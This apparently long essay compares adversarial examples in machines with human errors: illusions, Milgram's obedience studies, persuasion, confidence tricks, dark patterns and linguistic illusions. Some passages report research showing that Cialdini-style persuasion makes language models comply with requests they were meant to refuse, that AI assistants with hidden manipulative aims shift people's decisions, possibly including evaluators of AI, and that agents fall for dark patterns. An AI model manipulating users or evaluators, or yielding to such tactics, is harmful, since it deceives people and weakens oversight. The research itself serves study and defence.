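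Machine-learning researchers use the term "natural adversarial example" for unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Illusions arguably qualify too, because they cause predictable errors in a known direction, transfer between people and even to other species, and are errors by a standard the viewer accepts, measurement with a ruler. However, Weiss and colleagues' calculation suggests that some illusions are the best answer available from poor data, so a robust machine ought to make the same mistake. This objection is strong for the faint rhombus, where the information is weak, but less convincing for the Müller-Lyer lines, whose lengths are as clear on the page as the dog in an altered photograph.

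### Misdirection and flashing lights

People can also miss something in full view. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked viewers to count the passes in a film of a ball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Magicians combine it with false cues. Gustav Kuhn and Michael Land filmed a magician who tossed a ball twice and then only pretended to toss it. About two thirds of viewers reported seeing the ball go up when the magician's gaze followed the imaginary throw, compared with about a third when the magician looked at the hand hiding the ball. Here the attacker leaves the object unchanged and manipulates what the viewer attends to or expects.

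Some images harm viewers without deceiving them. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television alternated red and blue about twelve times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children, and many had suffered seizures. In susceptible people, flicker at such rates can make large groups of neurons in the visual cortex fire together, and the activity may spread. The viewers saw the flashes correctly, so this was not an adversarial example in the usual sense. It was more like an input that crashes a program. The producers meant no harm, but in 2016 a man sent a flashing image to the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, and caused a seizure. Broadcasters can screen for this hazard fairly easily because they can measure what triggers it, and a common rule permits no more than three flashes a second.

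### Illusions shown to machines

In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of ordinary video, then showed it the "rotating snakes", a still pattern of rings that people see turning. The predicted frames also contained rotation. Nobody had trained the network on illusions, so the result was evidence that learning to predict natural scenes can be enough to produce an illusion.

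Results from vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are harder to interpret because the models' training data include the famous figures and explanations of them. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) altered ten illusions so that they were no longer illusions, for example by giving the two Müller-Lyer lines obviously different lengths. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, called most of the altered pictures illusions, and nearly all of them when the question described the picture as an illusion. They even reported illusions in some of the plain drawings included as controls.

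The next generation of models had the same problem. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions and required correct answers to both "are they the same?" and "are they different?". GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the classic versions but 4.5% on versions with the opposite answer, although people could easily see the change. When the researchers removed the misleading context, its score still fell, from 96.6% to 52.2%. Trouble seeing the difference may therefore account for about half the drop, and memory of the famous figure for the rest. Other models failed for other reasons, and some Qwen models seemed limited mainly by weak vision. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) proposes editing the misleading context out of the image before the model answers, with a different edit for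 each type of illusion.

Newer models do better on some of these points. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When asked which line *looked* longer, it usually gave the answer that people give, even if the question stated that the lines were equal. Watanabe also reversed the misleading parts of each figure, so that always answering "top" or "left" would score 50%. When Sonnet could reason first, it chose the illusory side in 85% of the answers that named a side. Haiku without reasoning scored 55%, close to chance.

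When the question included a false statement that the other line was slightly longer, Sonnet mostly agreed on plain drawings but not on illusory ones, which resembles Fodor's point about people. With reasoning, Sonnet almost always named the direction in which people would see the rotating snakes turn, and its answer reversed when Watanabe reversed the pattern. But in at least 92% of trials, both models also said that a version that looks still to people was rotating. They also gave the illusory answer for four other figures just as often when the cause of the illusion was missing.

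Watanabe concludes that Sonnet's answers may come from something like perception or from having learned how people describe such pictures, and that the data cannot show which. The near-perfect answers about actual length are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the lines were equal in every two-line illusory drawing and a model could have answered correctly from memory. Real differences of 10% appeared only in drawings without the misleading context, where Sonnet detected at least 99% of them. Sonnet has not been tested on real differences inside an illusion, which GPT-5 usually failed to notice.

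## From the 1960s: obedience and small steps toward serious harm

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram had participants give a stranger what most of them believed were painful electric shocks. Many objected, but in his best-known experiment a majority continued to the end because a researcher told them to. People can act on the knowledge that a figure is an illusion, but these participants continued despite what they knew about the shocks.

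### Milgram's procedure

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips read "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role. He then saw the learner strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist.

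The teacher sat at a fake shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words, and after each wrong answer he had to give a shock one switch higher than the last. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then made no more sound. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, which began with a polite request and ended with a claim that the teacher had no choice. If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

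Fourteen Yale psychology students read a description of the experiment and predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would reach the last switch. Of the 40 men who took part, 26 did. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts. Many participants sweated, trembled or stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter.

Milgram arrived at this set-up by trial and error. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites Nestar Russell's account of how Milgram kept revising the procedure to obtain high rates of compliance. This process resembles a black-box attack, but Milgram hid nothing comparable to a perturbation in an image, since the switches had labels and the participants could hear the pounding.

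### Which pressures mattered

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results against his handwritten data sheets. The table gives some of these results.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 |
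| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

Obedience was lower when the victim was closer and when the experimenter was farther away. The strongest influence was whether the experimenter explicitly ordered participants to increase the shocks. Milgram also repeated the study in a dingy office in Bridgeport, with no visible link to Yale, and 19 of 40 people gave the maximum shock. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting, although textbooks often cite the Bridgeport result as evidence that a prestigious setting increases obedience.

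In the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment where obeying meant going to 450 volts, 43.6% of participants obeyed. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 92.5% across versions, so the average depends on which versions Milgram happened to run. An obedience rate therefore means little without a description of the pressure on participants, just as a classifier's accuracy under attack means little without the perturbation budget. Descriptions of the pressure are also imperfect, because recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prompts.

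Ethics rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped the procedure at 150 volts, where the learner in one of Milgram's versions first protests aloud. In that version, 79% of the people who went past this point continued to the last switch. Burger found that 70% of 40 people were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's data. If 79% of those 70% had continued to the end, the final rate would have been about 55%, compared with Milgram's 65%. Another 30 people first saw one person refuse, and 63% of them were still ready to go on, a much smaller effect than Milgram found with two dissenters.

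Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, tested 80 people in Poland with a ten-switch version of the experiment, and 90% pressed all ten. This figure is not directly comparable with Burger's, because Burger counted only people who were ready to continue after the tenth shock. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, again found that 90% pressed all ten, this time in a group of 40. In another group of 40, who had first taught the learner the material, 77.5% did so. The difference could be due to chance, though the second group did need more prompting.

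### Disbelief and loyalty to science

Some participants may have seen through the deception. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had thought it probable. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, by Gina Perry and colleagues, uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If doubt made people more willing to continue, Milgram's totals overstate how many would knowingly hurt someone. Doubt might also explain part of the effect of closeness, since it is easier to doubt the shocks when the learner is behind a wall.

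But participants reported their beliefs afterward, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a reason to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, argue that general disbelief cannot easily explain how people behaved in the experiments and their replications, or how they described the experience. The trembling and stuttering are also hard to explain if participants thought the shocks were fake.

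According to PsyPost, most obedient participants said in recorded interviews that they continued because the learner was not really being harmed. They could believe this without thinking the shocks were fake, because the experimenter had assured them that the shocks caused no permanent damage. Someone who trusted this assurance was acting on false information from an apparent expert. In the comparison with machines, this weakness is separate from being unable to refuse despite knowing the facts, which better information would not fix.

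In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants were "engaged followers" who identified with the experimenter and thought the research worthwhile, rather than people obeying blindly. They point out that the fourth prompt, the only outright order, was the least successful. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that this prompt contradicted an earlier promise that people could leave, and that a polite request from an authority can work as a command. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when the study was described as a marketing test with no scientific purpose.

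Recordings of 136 sessions are also evidence against the loyalty account. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked whether participants carried out all five steps of the memory test for each shock, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that fully obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4% of these sequences, compared with 30.6% for people who later quit. The most common violation in obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. Someone devoted to the science would presumably have protected the test, although stress could produce the same mistakes.

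### From a small request to a large one

People may also have gone so far because each step was small. The first increase doubled the voltage, from 15 to 30, but the last raised it by only 3%, from 435 to 450. Someone who has just given 285 volts has no obvious reason to refuse 300, and refusing suggests that the earlier shocks were wrong too.

Milgram's data cannot show how much the small steps mattered, because none of the 23 versions began at a high voltage or changed the size of the steps. Small steps were clearly not enough on their own, because when teachers could choose the level from the same 30 switches, only one in 40 went to the end.

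The best-known evidence about gradual requests comes from two experiments on the "foot-in-the-door technique" that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. In the first, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked to send five or six men into their homes for two hours to list every household product, with freedom to look in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier request.

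In the second experiment, a researcher asked residents to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed without an earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small sign on the same subject about two weeks before. Even signing a petition to keep California beautiful raised the rate to 47%. A different person made the second request, so obligation to the first caller could not explain the result. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to something small start to see themselves as people who help.

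Later results were weaker. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the research in 1983 and found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. A year later, James Dillard and colleagues concluded that the effect was small even under the best conditions. Burger's 1999 review found that the effect was stronger when people actually carried out the first request and could reverse when the same person immediately asked for more.

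Milgram's experimenter did that with shock after shock, so the foot-in-the-door effect is a poor explanation of his results. The difficulty of stopping may matter more. Freedman and Fraser's participants decided on each request separately, and refusing by telephone was easy, whereas Milgram's participants had to break off a task in front of the person running it. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of different versions of Milgram's experiment, in which an average of 54.6% of participants went to the end when stopping required a confrontation with the experimenter, compared with 11.3% when it did not. Confidence tricksters can also make a victim reluctant to break off.

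### Hurried seminarians and the argument about character

Much milder pressure can also change what people do. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson reported an experiment on 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk and walked to another building to give it, passing a man slumped in a doorway who coughed and groaned. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who thought they were just on time and 10% of those who thought they were late.

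Half of the students were going to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger. Of these students, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but Darley and Batson treated the difference as possibly due to chance. Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that being in a hurry affects whether people help than that moral reflection has no effect.

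The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such results to argue against virtue ethics, the tradition that bases morality on good character. Harman argued in 1999 that people habitually attribute behaviour to character when the situation produces it, and that ordinary character traits may not exist. In his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, Doris accepted that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in examinations, but denied that most people have broad traits that hold across very different situations. He advised people to avoid dangerous situations instead of relying on their character to withstand them.

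Some virtue ethicists answer that Aristotle never thought virtue was common, and that 14 of Milgram's 40 men did refuse. Doris responds that an ideal few people reach is a poor guide for everyone else. Rachana Kamtekar argued that a virtue is a way of reasoning about what matters in a situation, so identical behaviour is the wrong test of it. A hurried seminarian might have been torn between the man in the doorway and the people waiting for him. John Sabini and Maury Silver thought Milgram had exposed a specific weakness: people lose confidence in their moral judgement when others calmly disagree, and they are afraid of embarrassment.

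There is also a statistical objection. Neither Milgram nor Darley and Batson observed the same person in many situations, which is what a test of consistency requires. Doris relied on a study of schoolchildren from the 1920s, in which the average correlation between honesty in one situation and honesty in another was about 0.23. If *r* is that correlation, the expected correlation between two averages, each taken over *k* comparable situations, is

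*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

For ten situations this gives 2.3 / 3.07, or about 0.75. Character can therefore predict a person's average conduct quite well, even though it predicts conduct on any single occasion badly. This supports much of the everyday idea of character, but it gives little reassurance about manipulation, because a manipulator chooses the occasion. Similarly, a classifier with high accuracy on ordinary photographs can fail under attack because the attacker chooses the input.

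### Social pressure on language models

Researchers have applied similar pressures to language models, which learn from text that people have written. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team. The principles include authority, commitment (getting a small agreement first) and social proof (saying that others do the same). In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for things it was supposed to refuse. It complied 72% of the time when the prompt used one of the principles and 33% of the time with control prompts.

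Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations about making regulated drugs, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. All seven principles had some effect. Authority raised the rate from 25% to 35%, and starting with a smaller request raised it from 47% to 83%. The models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. The researchers had chosen drugs for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so the increase is more informative than the rates.

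These experiments show that some cues make both people and several models more compliant, but not that the cause is the same. For example, the large effect of making a smaller request first need not involve anything like a wish to be consistent. When the second request arrives, the conversation already contains a full answer to a similar question, and a model trained to continue text may produce another similar answer. Freedman and Fraser dealt with the equivalent problem in people by changing both the subject and the person asking. A comparable test on a model would begin with an unrelated favour.

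Meincke and colleagues attribute the effects to patterns in human writing, reinforced by training that rewards cooperative answers. Words such as "commitment" and "liking" describe the prompts well enough, but they are only an analogy for what happens inside the model. The comparison with Milgram is weaker still, because these conversations had no protesting victim and no series of increasingly harmful acts.

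In 2023, Gati Aher and colleagues imitated Milgram's experiment more closely by having a language model play 100 participants in a written version. About three quarters of the simulated participants went to the last switch. The model was predicting what a character would do in one of the most famous experiments in psychology, so it may have relied on memory as much as the models that called altered drawings illusions did.

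Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested how closely models' answers match people's by making small changes of wording that greatly altered a question's meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even those of CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on human responses from psychology experiments. Different models also gave very different answers to new questions.

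## From the 1970s: biases, confidence tricks and deceptive design

Milgram's participants could see who was pressing them to continue, but in the 1970s psychologists began to show that people's answers also shift with details that exert no obvious pressure, such as a random number or the wording of a choice. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with heuristics, simple rules that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgement. They compared these rules to the way people judge distance. Faraway objects usually look less sharp than near ones, so sharpness is a fair guide, but in haze people overestimate distances.

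### Anchors and frames

Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop only at 10 or 65. People watched it stop, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then guessed the true percentage. According to Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring and suggested that people start from the number they are shown and adjust too little. *Ok Google* describes a later version in which people read either 100 or 50,000 before estimating how many babies are born in the United States each day. Many Labs 1, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, also found the effect.

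Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, showed that wording can reverse a preference. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students were offered the same options, described by the number of deaths instead of the number saved. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, under which 400 people would die, over the second, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

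Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for less than the one before. If felt value grows with the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 for certain is worth 14.1, while the gamble is worth 8.2 (a one-in-three chance of 24.5), so people take the certain option. Losing 400 for certain is then worth −20, while the gamble is worth −16.3 (a two-in-three chance of −24.5), so people take the gamble.

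Whether the students made an error is debatable. Neither answer is wrong on its own, and "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that the difference disappeared when the options specified "exactly" 200 and 400, though later experiments have produced conflicting results.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems avoids this difficulty. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both choices ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed 86 other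 people the combined options, all of them chose the better pair. Someone who controls how the choices are divided up can therefore make most people give up $10 for nothing.

### Good rules and chosen environments

Gigerenzer defended Helmholtz's unconscious inferences by arguing that a mind cannot go beyond the information given without risking error. He defends heuristics similarly, calling a rule ecologically rational if it works well in the environment where people normally use it. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the American students correctly chose San Diego, and so did all the German students, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio. Choosing the name they recognised worked because newspapers mention large cities more often.

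On this view, some responses to framing are also sensible, since a speaker who mentions the lives saved is often hinting that the programme is good. Tversky and Kahneman had called heuristics useful from the start. In 1996 they replied that many biases persist even in the formats that Gigerenzer considered more natural.

Gigerenzer gives a good defence of heuristics in ordinary life, but they are still vulnerable to an attacker, who can choose the environment. An advertiser, for example, can make a poor product as recognisable as a good one. Suppose that a rule gives the right answer in 80% of ordinary cases, and that attackers create 5% of the cases a person meets and make the rule fail in all of them. Overall accuracy falls only to 0.95 × 80% = 76%, so the person has little reason to give up the rule.

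### A network trained to steer people

Psychologists found these biases largely by guessing what would mislead people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead used a machine to search for weaknesses. Their study is the closest equivalent in humans to an attack on a classifier.

The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on records of people doing a simple task. This model learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and what followed them. The researchers then fixed the model's weights and trained a second network, the adversary, by trial and error to manipulate it. The adversary controlled the rewards or the pictures that came next, and it earned points when the model behaved as the researchers wanted. They used the model because training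 the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many sessions.

Finally, new people did the task while the adversary controlled it. In two of the three tasks, the imitation also updated its memory from each person's real choices, and the adversary used that memory to select its next action. This was a black-box attack through a substitute model, and it transferred to people.

In the first task, people made 100 choices between two squares. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, a limit that served as its perturbation budget. The imitation had learned from 484 people who did the same task in an earlier experiment, reported in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The adversary led 157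 new people to choose the target 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Against the imitation, it reached 76.4%.

In simulations, the adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, it assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player didn't see them. If the player did choose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded choices of the target more often. Some players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left.

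These tactics depended on the victim. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. This adversary steered Q-learning to the target 73.4% of the time, but the model that imitated people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained against that model steered Q-learning to the target only 55.2% of the time. People's choices therefore had exploitable habits that this simple learning algorithm lacked.

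The second task had 350 trials. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and got no information about how the person was doing. The imitation had learned from 770 people. In 139 new people, the adversary's order produced an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but spread them out enough to keep people from becoming alert. The researchers excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so both averages leave out the least careful people.

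The third task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round a person received 20 monetary units and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum, so the investor lost money if it returned 0 or 25%. One adversary was trained to maximise its earnings against a model that imitated 232 people, and then played 209 new investors. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. A second adversary, designed to equalise the two sides' earnings, played 155 people and left a smaller gap than random repayments did, which suggests that the same method can also steer people toward a fair result.

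The effect was large in the first task, but it is doubtful that people were making a mistake. They saw the target produce a reward more often, so preferring it was reasonable. In the second task, pressing the bar for the wrong shape was clearly an error, but the attack added only about two errors in 350 trials. Neither effect comes close to that of attacks on undefended image classifiers, which can make nearly every answer wrong.

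Later work suggests that the first attack did not need a trained network. Dan and Loewenstein had announced an international competition for the best way to bias choices in the two-option task. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry written by hand on the assumption that people like regularity. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and broke off the pattern when a person tried the other option. The 262 people who faced it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as in Dezfouli's experiment. They earned about 25 rewards each, the number expected from choosing at random. Participants who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28.

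Shani-Narkiss and colleagues beat every other entry in the competition, which tested 3,521 people. But Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models work better than psychological principles. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule came from a model called CATIE, which combines several known tendencies, such as repeating the last choice and following a trend. These accounts probably differ because the competition had two tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' hand-written entry reacted to each person's choices, while the CATIE schedule was probably the best of those fixed in advance. The reactive entry beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points.

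Such strong steering is unusual outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review of "nudges", which are small changes in how organisations present choices. After correcting for unpublished failures, the review estimated an average effect close to zero. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm decided every reward that participants saw, whereas people in daily life have other sources of information.

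### The lost ring

The adversary in the trust game arrived at the same strategy as an old swindle, in which the victim does well at first. Confidence tricksters can also control much of what a victim sees and hears. In 2011 the computer scientist Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson, an expert on scams, analysed tricks that Wilson and his colleagues had played on unsuspecting people for the BBC television series *The Real Hustle*. They identified seven principles that such tricks exploit. The table applies five of them to a trick on a barman.

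| Stage | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A woman befriends the barman and lets him overhear that her cheap ring is a valuable one. | Distraction: he pays attention to her and not to the ring. |
| She leaves, then telephones in distress and asks him to look for the ring. | Kindness: most people want to help. |
| A customer, who is her accomplice, has "found" the ring and wants something for it. She offers a £200 reward. | Need and greed: the barman sees a chance to profit. |
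| The barman tells the customer that the reward is only £20. | Dishonesty: his own lie makes him less likely to ask for advice or complain later. |
| The customer haggles, and the barman gives him £50 from the till. | Time: he decides before anyone has examined the ring. |

The woman never comes back. Most of what the barman believed would usually have been reasonable, since people who sound upset about a lost ring usually have lost one, and the finder is usually a stranger to them. Here the two apparently independent witnesses, the woman and the finder, were working together. The opinion of a jeweller outside the tricksters' control would have exposed the trick, just as measuring the lines with a ruler exposes the Müller-Lyer illusion. Stajano and Wilson had no comparison group, so their analysis is a useful classification but cannot show how much each stage contributed.

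Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI come closer to measuring this. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned AI assistants to 233 people who were considering financial and emotional decisions. Assistants with a hidden manipulative aim significantly changed people's preferences. Those that were also given established psychological tactics were no more effective. A similar influence on people who evaluate AI systems could distort their judgements of those systems.

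### Deceptive design

A website can exploit some of the same weaknesses in millions of people at once. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that steer users against their own interests. According to The Regulatory Review's *Dark Patterns Cannot Stay in the Dark* (2022), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues found them on 11.1% of the websites they studied, and more often on popular ones.

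Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well such designs work. They told nearly 2,000 American adults that they had been enrolled in a paid identity-protection service, and let them accept or decline it. When the choice was presented plainly, 11.3% accepted. A mild version recommended accepting and made people click through an extra screen and give a reason before they could decline, and 25.8% accepted. An aggressive version added several screens of warnings and a confusingly worded question, and 41.9% accepted.

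The plain version shows how many people would accept without manipulation, a baseline for counting errors that most studies of manipulation lack. For every 100 people who accepted the aggressive version, about 27 would have accepted anyway (11.3 / 41.9), so the design changed the decision of the other 73. It made little difference whether participants read that the service cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version, but this does not settle whether more intelligent people are less biased in general.

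In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective. Hidden information and trick questions leave people mistaken about what they are agreeing to. Obstruction makes refusing harder, so it can work even on people who know what they want, as the pressure in Milgram's laboratory did.

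The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over such designs in June 2023. JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) reports that the agency accused the company of "duping millions of consumers" into joining Prime, its subscription service, and making it hard to leave. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the regulators objected to buried details about price and automatic renewal, and to misleading labels on the buttons for declining, such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The complaint also said that Amazon's own staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about a war, and that managers had slowed or rejected clearer designs because these reduced subscriptions. If that is true, the company kept designs because of their measured effect on customers, much as a black-box attacker keeps changes that work.

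Amazon settled in September 2025, shortly after a judge ruled that its sign-up process broke consumer law. Fortune (2025) reports a civil penalty of $1 billion and $1.5 billion in refunds for about 35 million customers, or roughly $43 each on average. B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime enrollment* notes that Amazon had to simplify cancellation but did not admit wrongdoing.

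The settlement binds only Amazon, and general rules are still patchy. The FTC wrote a rule that would have made cancelling any subscription as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis. In the same month, California began requiring companies to let customers cancel by the method they had used to subscribe. Since 2023, consent obtained through dark patterns has not counted under the state's privacy law. The European Union has banned deceptive interfaces on online platforms since February 2024. A misleading button is harder to measure than flashes per second, so regulators have to argue about how a design affects its users.

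### The same designs and AI agents

People increasingly ask AI agents to shop and fill in forms for them, and researchers have tested whether agents fall for the same designs. *SusBench* (2025) inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 real websites and gave five agents 313 tasks. It also tested human participants on the designs. People and agents were both most susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and were better at resisting more blatant designs.

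AI agents may be more vulnerable to dark patterns than people are. In December 2025 Phil Cuvin, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang published *DECEPTICON*, a set of 700 tasks in which dark patterns succeeded against leading agents more than 70% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. These rates are for agents from 2025 and may not hold for current ones.

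The causes may also differ. A hurried shopper may overlook a pre-ticked box, whereas an agent may read the text beside it and leave it ticked because the user gave no instruction about it. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) looked for causes by changing what six agents could see. Most of them fell for more dark patterns when they could see the page as an image as well as read its code. Prominent buttons may attract agents as they attract people, but most agents also completed fewer tasks with vision switched on, so the images may simply have confused them. Telling the agents to avoid dark patterns, in increasingly specific terms, reduced their susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

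## From 1979: sentences that people and language models misread

Companies write some trick questions to mislead customers, but people also misread short, plain sentences that nobody wrote to cheat them. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, call these sentences linguistic illusions. The faulty word in them is always in full view, unlike the perturbation in an altered photograph.

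### Four sentences

In 1979 the psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich discussed the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it to mean that doctors should treat every head injury, however slight, but it actually means that people should ignore every head injury, however trivial. It has the same structure as "No missile is too small to be banned", which means that governments should ban every missile, however small.

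In *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023) asked 58 people to rate how much sense such sentences made, from 1 to 7. Sentences like Wason and Reich's averaged 4.5. Sensible ones, such as "Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored", averaged 5.7, and versions with a substitution such as "trivial" for "severe" averaged 3.2. Earlier studies found that people often still misread the sentences after being explicitly taught how "too … to" works. People with better working memory slowed down at the difficult words but made the mistake just as often.

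In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", although in the Bible Noah built the ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that Erickson and Mattson's participants gave the mistaken answer to 52.3% of such questions, even though they knew the correct name and had read a warning that some questions might be faulty. When they instead judged a statement that began with "Moses", the rate fell to 26.5%. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the error.

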